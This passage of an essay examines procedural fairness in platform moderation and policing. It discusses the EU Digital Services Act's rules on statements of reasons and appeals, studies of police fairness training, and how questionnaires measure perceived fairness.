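Bots also handle different cases. By Zhou and colleagues' counts, 55 per cent of the bots' messages were about problems with the account, such as being too new or having too few points from other users, compared with 18 per cent of team messages and 15 per cent of individuals' messages. The owner of a new account can comply by waiting, so many of these users could comply without changing their behaviour or their minds. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation and was larger for harmful or illegal content.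 But moderators may leave the clear cases to bots and handle the difficult ones themselves, in which case bots and moderators would deal with different people even within a single type.

Even if bots did cause more compliance, that would be a consequence of the process, which a consequentialist would count as a benefit if the rules are good. It wouldn't make the process fair or show that users thought it fair. Suppose a community bans criticism of its moderators, and a bot removes a man's complaint about them. He goes back to posting about football as often as before and never mentions the moderators again. By this measure, he has complied almost perfectly, whether he was persuaded or concluded that nobody would listen.

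The Twitter survey also suggests that perceived fairness and compliance are only weakly related. Users who thought the process fair were slightly less likely to break the rules again within 90 days, but perceived fairness and past violations together explained only 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. How much users valued feeling safe on Twitter predicted reoffending about as well as perceived fairness did. Tyler's research on courts and police gives platforms reason to hope that fair treatment will produce obedience, but on this evidence any effect is small. A platform that cared only about obedience might find cheaper ways to get it.

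### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022 and fully applicable since February 2024, requires platforms to give reasons and allow appeals whether or not this makes users more likely to follow the rules. It covers decisions to remove or demote content, suspend accounts, and restrict payments. The payment restrictions matter to people who earn a living from their videos.

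Under Article 17, the platform must give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons, no later than the date on which the restriction takes effect. The statement must set out:

- what the platform has restricted
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated means to reach the decision
- which law or which of its own terms the content broke, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision

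A bare link to the guidelines would not be enough. In Gonçalves's experiment, such a link lowered trust. The duty doesn't extend to deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

Article 20 requires platforms, other than those run by small companies, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported illegal content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints. The platform could use a language model to draft responses, but it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform.

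These duties have more than one possible justification. Giving users specific reasons and a second look helps to correct mistakes, and it also treats them as people who can understand a rule and answer for themselves. Unlike the English rule on judicial review, the duties still apply when a complaint would probably change nothing. If the woman whose video showed her neighbour's address lived in the EU, a platform would have to tell her which rule she had broken and consider her complaint, even though the removal was correct. The Act doesn't require the platform to hear her before removing the video.

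## Does what people perceive as fair show what is fair?

In experiments, students valued a say that came after the decision, and job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether software made many mistakes or few. It is tempting to draw a moral conclusion from findings like these:

1. People value fair procedures apart from their results.
2. So fair procedures matter morally apart from their results.

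Even good experiments on people's attitudes can't establish by themselves what deserves to be valued. People can care about things that don't matter and overlook things that do, so the argument needs another premise to connect what people value with what deserves to be valued.

Psychologists sometimes recommend fair procedures because they win cooperation, and sometimes because it is right to treat people fairly. In a chapter of *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021), Catriona Mackenzie observes that psychologists tend to assume the moral claim rather than argue for it.

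The missing premise could be that people's perceptions are evidence of what is fair, that they matter because people's self-respect depends on them, or that they matter because they cause trust and obedience. Two imaginary platforms help test these proposals. The first invites appeals that nobody reads and sends everyone a warm, plausible reply, so most users call the process fair. The second has trained reviewers who read every appeal and apply the rules consistently, but most users believe it is rigged.

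### Complaints as evidence of unfairness

In another chapter of Meyerson and colleagues' book, the philosopher Natalie Stoljar discusses racial profiling, in which police act on a person's race and not only on behaviour. David Boonin, who reluctantly defends some profiling, argues that the outrage it causes isn't itself a moral objection, and that critics have to show the outrage is justified. Stoljar answers that profiling also causes fear and damages people's sense of worth. Stoljar also treats people's experience as "defeasible evidence" of real disrespect, which counts unless something stronger outweighs it. If Black drivers of expensive cars say that police stop them for no reason and treat them like criminals, their reports are some evidence that the police are disrespecting them.

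Besides relying on this evidence, Stoljar argues that profiling treats criminality as part of the nature of a group's members, and that this is a moral mistake about them even if the crime statistics are correct. If so, profiling is disrespectful whether or not its targets feel disrespected.

Morin-Martel, on the Blog of the APA, argues that a shared perception of unfairness is stronger evidence when it comes from a marginalised group. Unfair treatment in court would be consistent with the discrimination these groups often face in jobs, housing and education. Some philosophers also think that marginalised people notice injustices that others miss. Morin-Martel concludes that anyone who rejects such a group's complaint has the burden of proving it unfounded.

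How strongly a complaint suggests that a procedure is unfair depends on how much more often people object to unfair procedures than to fair ones. Suppose 30 per cent of procedures are unfair. If people object to 80 per cent of the unfair ones and 20 per cent of the fair ones, a procedure they object to has a 63 per cent chance of being unfair. If they object to 60 per cent of the unfair ones and 50 per cent of the fair ones, the chance is only 34 per cent, barely above the initial 30 per cent. A history of discrimination is a reason to raise that initial figure. If marginalised people see injustice more clearly, as some claim, their complaints probably distinguish well between fair and unfair procedures.

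Evidence other than people's perceptions can confirm or refute a complaint of unfairness. Morin-Martel cites studies that support Black Americans' belief that the justice system treats them unfairly, including evidence that courts disproportionately detain Black people before trial. Some people on the far right believe that courts punished the January 6 rioters at the US Capitol more harshly than people arrested in the protests after George Floyd's death, but an analysis of court records found no such disparity.

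This approach works for both platforms. Users' satisfaction with the sham appeal is evidence that someone reads their appeals, but it stops being evidence once we learn that nobody does. Similarly, a thorough audit could show that the distrusted platform is fair. In both cases, facts about the process determine whether it is fair, so people's perceptions don't make it fair.

The approach also gives limited support to the original inference. If so many people care about hearings that can't change the result, this is some evidence that such hearings matter. But the instrumentalist can reply, as in the case of the shop robber, that such intuitions come from ordinary cases.

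### Perceptions that affect self-respect

If the relational theory is right about self-respect, even mistaken perceptions can matter, because someone who wrongly believes that a court ignored her may still feel worthless. Mackenzie draws on the philosopher Robin Dillon's idea of "basal" self-respect, a basic emotional sense that one's life has value, which social exclusion can damage.

Like the relational theory, this argument can be consequentialist or can rest on each person's claim to the conditions for self-respect. Both versions have difficulty with the two platforms if only people's actual feelings matter, because the sham appeal protects users' self-respect until they discover the sham, while the honest platform damages its users' self-respect. The honest platform does have a reason to reassure its users, for example by publishing how its reviewers decide. But if some users would be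 satisfied only if reviewers favoured them, the platform would have to become less fair to seem fairer to them.

On a more plausible version of this view, whether a process respects people depends on what they could reasonably conclude from their treatment. Mackenzie quotes the political philosopher Christian Schemmel, who thinks that what an institution's action expresses depends partly on "how those subject to the action may reasonably understand it". A user who has seen good evidence that reviewers follow the rules can't reasonably take a rejection as an insult. But someone deceived by the sham appeal can reasonably believe that a person listened to her. To condemn the sham, a defender of this view has to ask what the deceived person could reasonably conclude if she knew the facts. Facts about the process then determine whether it respects her, and her feelings are only evidence of that.

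### Perceptions that cause trust and obedience

The remaining argument is consequentialist. People who think an authority is fair are more likely to trust and obey it. This argument supports whatever makes people think they are being treated fairly, whether or not they are.

*The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019) illustrates the danger with street stops in Chicago. Garry McCarthy, who became head of the city's police in 2011, summarised procedural fairness as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it". He wanted officers to explain each stop politely, which he called "selling" it. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. A later analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union suggested that in nearly half of them the officer had not recorded reasonable suspicion, the legal ground for a stop.

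People may accept stops like these because they take courtesy as a sign that the stop was justified. Allan Lind, who developed the group-value model with Tyler, later suggested that when people can't judge a result directly, they judge it by how they were treated. A driver rarely knows whether an officer had a good reason to stop her, so she may assume that a respectful officer had one. That is often a sensible guess, but a police department can exploit it by training officers to be courteous while pressing them to make more stops. Thacher also quotes training advice that officers should show interest in what people say "even if it is not going to change anything".

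A consequentialist can object to Chicago's approach because unjustified stops are bad consequences, even when officers are polite. Police in Milwaukee also made many stops, but their chief encouraged them to give warnings instead of tickets and to avoid intrusive searches. This spares people fines and arrests, so someone who counts all the consequences may well prefer it. But someone who counts only obedience has no reason to prefer it if Chicago's residents obey just as readily. That person would also approve of the sham appeal as long as it kept users obedient, and would call the honest platform a failure.

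### Does fairer policing change what people think?

The argument from trust works only if authorities can improve perceptions of their fairness by behaving more fairly. The evidential argument needs a similar link between conduct and perception, because complaints are weak evidence about a procedure if people would make them however it worked. Most research on this link concerns the police.

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the common view that fair treatment makes people more law-abiding. People who think the police are fair do tend to obey the law, but some people may be inclined both to trust authority and to obey it. Tyler replied that experiments in other fields support a causal link. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), Nagin and Telep updated their review and found some encouraging results, such as that community policing with elements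 of procedural fairness seemed to improve people's opinion of the police. But they still found little evidence that fairer treatment makes people see the police as more legitimate and therefore obey the law more.

Their main objection is that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of historical, cultural, community and family influences, so one or two polite encounters are unlikely to change those views much. They still believe that fair treatment has social value whether or not it reduces crime.

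*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on 120 high-crime residential streets in Tucson, Cambridge and Houston. For nine months, officers with 40 hours of training in procedural fairness patrolled half of the streets, and officers without it patrolled the rest. Observers who didn't know which officers had been trained rode along and rated their behaviour. Researchers also surveyed residents before and after.

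| What the researchers measured | Effect of the training, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of officers' behaviour, rated by observers | +0.39 | Yes |
| Disrespect by officers, rated by observers | −0.51 | Yes |
| Residents' view of how fairly police treat people | +0.10 | No |
| Residents' view of police legitimacy on their street | −0.11 | No |
| Belief that police harass or mistreat people on the street | −0.47 | Yes |
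| Belief that police use too much force there | −0.34 | Yes |

The training made officers fairer, but residents' general view of police fairness hardly changed. This is a weak test of how people react to fair treatment, because many residents may never have met the trained officers, who provided only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets. Residents became less likely to think that police harassed people or used too much force. But the trained officers also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, so residents may have been reacting to the drop in arrests rather than to fairer treatment.

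Studies of people who did meet the police also find a weak connection between how officers behave and how fair people think the procedure was. Terpstra and van Wijck (2023), in *The Influence of Police Treatment and Decision-making on Perceptions of Procedural Justice*, studied traffic checks on moped drivers in two Dutch cities and found no evidence that fairer behaviour by officers made drivers think the procedure was fairer. Kooistra, Nivette and Dirkzwager (2025), in *Factors associated with encounter-specific police procedural justice perceptions among Dutch detainees*, report that observers' ratings of police behaviour are not strongly correlated with citizens' perceptions of the same behaviour. Worden and McLean (2017), in *Citizens’ Subjective Experience and Police Action*, found a modest effect, which came mostly from unfair behaviour lowering people's opinion of the procedure rather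 than fair behaviour raising it.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of police training that included at least one principle of procedural fairness. Across 14 evaluations, the training raised the odds that people reported fair treatment by 47 per cent. If half would have reported it without the training, about 60 per cent would report it with the training. The estimated effect on perceived legitimacy was at least as large, but it came from only seven evaluations and wasn't statistically significant, so whether the training affected legitimacy is uncertain.

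The clearest effects come from experiments in which people read about the police. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, people who read about a fair encounter gave the police an average trust score of 3.70, compared with 3.01 among those who read about an unfair one. That experiment compared good treatment with bad, whereas training usually makes ordinary treatment somewhat better. People may notice serious unfairness but miss small improvements, which would also explain Worden and McLean's result.

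If Nagin and Telep are right about lifelong influences, a person's opinion is poor evidence about a single encounter, but it may still be good evidence about how an institution has treated her community over the years. This supports Stoljar and Morin-Martel's argument, which concerns perceptions that members of a group share. But it also means that people may go on distrusting an institution long after it has reformed.

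### What a fairness questionnaire measures

Even an accurate report of people's perceptions may not show whether they value procedure apart from results. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) asked 58 people about software that had refused someone a loan. They measured procedural fairness by averaging agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with five statements, most of which came from earlier research on fairness at work.

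| Statement, in brief | What agreement may mean |
|---|---|
| The procedures are "free of bias" | The software makes few mistakes, or it treats people equally whether or not it is accurate |
| They "uphold ethical and moral standards" | The software respects people's rights, but the respondent chooses the standards, which could include producing good results |
| They "are fair" | Anything the respondent means by fairness |
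| They base decisions on facts, not personal biases and opinions | Mainly that the software uses good evidence and so is likely to be right |
| The applicant "is treated fairly" overall | The process was fair, or the applicant got the right decision |

Someone who cares only about accuracy could agree strongly with all five statements. The scale has no item on whether the applicant could state his case or appeal, so it leaves out the parts of a procedure that matter most in the debate about hearings.

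People with opposite opinions can also have the same average score. Suppose one person thinks the software is accurate but inhuman and rates the statements, in order, 5, 1, 3, 5 and 3. Another thinks it is careless but well-meaning and rates them 2, 5, 3, 2 and 5. Both average 3.4. One participant in the study wrote that "some bias and personal opinion is often necessary" to uphold ethical standards. For this person, agreeing with the first statement would be a reason to disagree with the second.

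Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who agreed with one of the five statements tended to agree with the others. That doesn't establish what the statements measure, since people who think software is accurate may rate it highly on everything. The fairness score also correlated strongly (0.78) with a measure of trust that included whether the software makes good decisions.

The study also suggests that explaining a procedure more fully can make it seem fairer, even when the procedure itself stays the same. All participants judged the same software, but they read different explanations. The average fairness score was 3.28 among people who saw only the facts the software used, and 3.91 among people who also saw how important each fact was and what changes would have got the loan approved. However, the study was a small pilot, and the difference was no longer clearly significant after the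 researchers adjusted for participants' gender.

Research on the police has similar problems. Thacher discusses an influential survey that measured the fairness of results partly by asking whether minority residents get worse service than white residents, and the fairness of procedures partly by asking whether police treat everyone equally. Many respondents would probably take these as the same question. In another study, questions about whether officers are neutral and listen to people were meant to measure procedure but were more closely related to questions about results. Findings that people care more about procedures than results are hard to interpret when the questions don't separate the two.

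Researchers have not yet worked out how to measure the perceived fairness of automated decisions. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 16 adapted scales written for human decisions, seven relied on single questions, and none used a scale validated for algorithmic decisions.

### How to find out what people value

Researchers could investigate why people want appeals by building on the choice between an official who seems bored but listens and one who seems fascinated but ignores what people say. They would have to vary independently how many mistakes an appeal corrects, how respectful it feels, and whether anyone really considers what the user wrote.

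Researchers could ask participants to choose between two appeal systems for a friend who will never learn how the chosen system works. In one, a person reads each appeal carefully but sends a curt reply. In the other, nobody reads the appeals, but users get a warm reply. Software finds and corrects the same mistakes in both. Participants couldn't choose for themselves, because anyone who knows that an appeal is a sham will not feel respected by it.

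A second question would adapt Clare's case to a reviewer who can get five strangers' appeals read by throwing away the friend's appeal unread. Everyone will receive the same warm reply, nobody will find out, and no decision will change.

| What the participant cares about | Real reading or warm sham? | Throw away one appeal so that five others are read? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | No preference | No preference |
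| People feeling respected | Warm sham | No preference |
| As much real respect as possible | Real reading | Yes |
| Respect owed to each person | Real reading | No |

Most people probably have more than one of these motives. Researchers could measure how much each matters by making the sham system more accurate and seeing when participants switch to it. Someone who cares only about results would switch as soon as it corrected one more mistake than the other system. Someone who thinks the friend is owed a reader might not switch until the difference was large.

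The answers would still need careful interpretation, because participants might think someone could find out, or might refuse to throw away the friend's appeal out of loyalty. Researchers could check for the first problem by asking participants what they expected to happen, and for the second by repeating the questions about a stranger.

Choices like these would also be better evidence about fairness than users' satisfaction. A satisfied user of the sham appeal doesn't know that nobody read what she wrote. A participant who rejects the sham knows both that nobody reads the appeal and that a real reading would not change the result, so the participant's judgement, though it could still be wrong, would be about the process itself.
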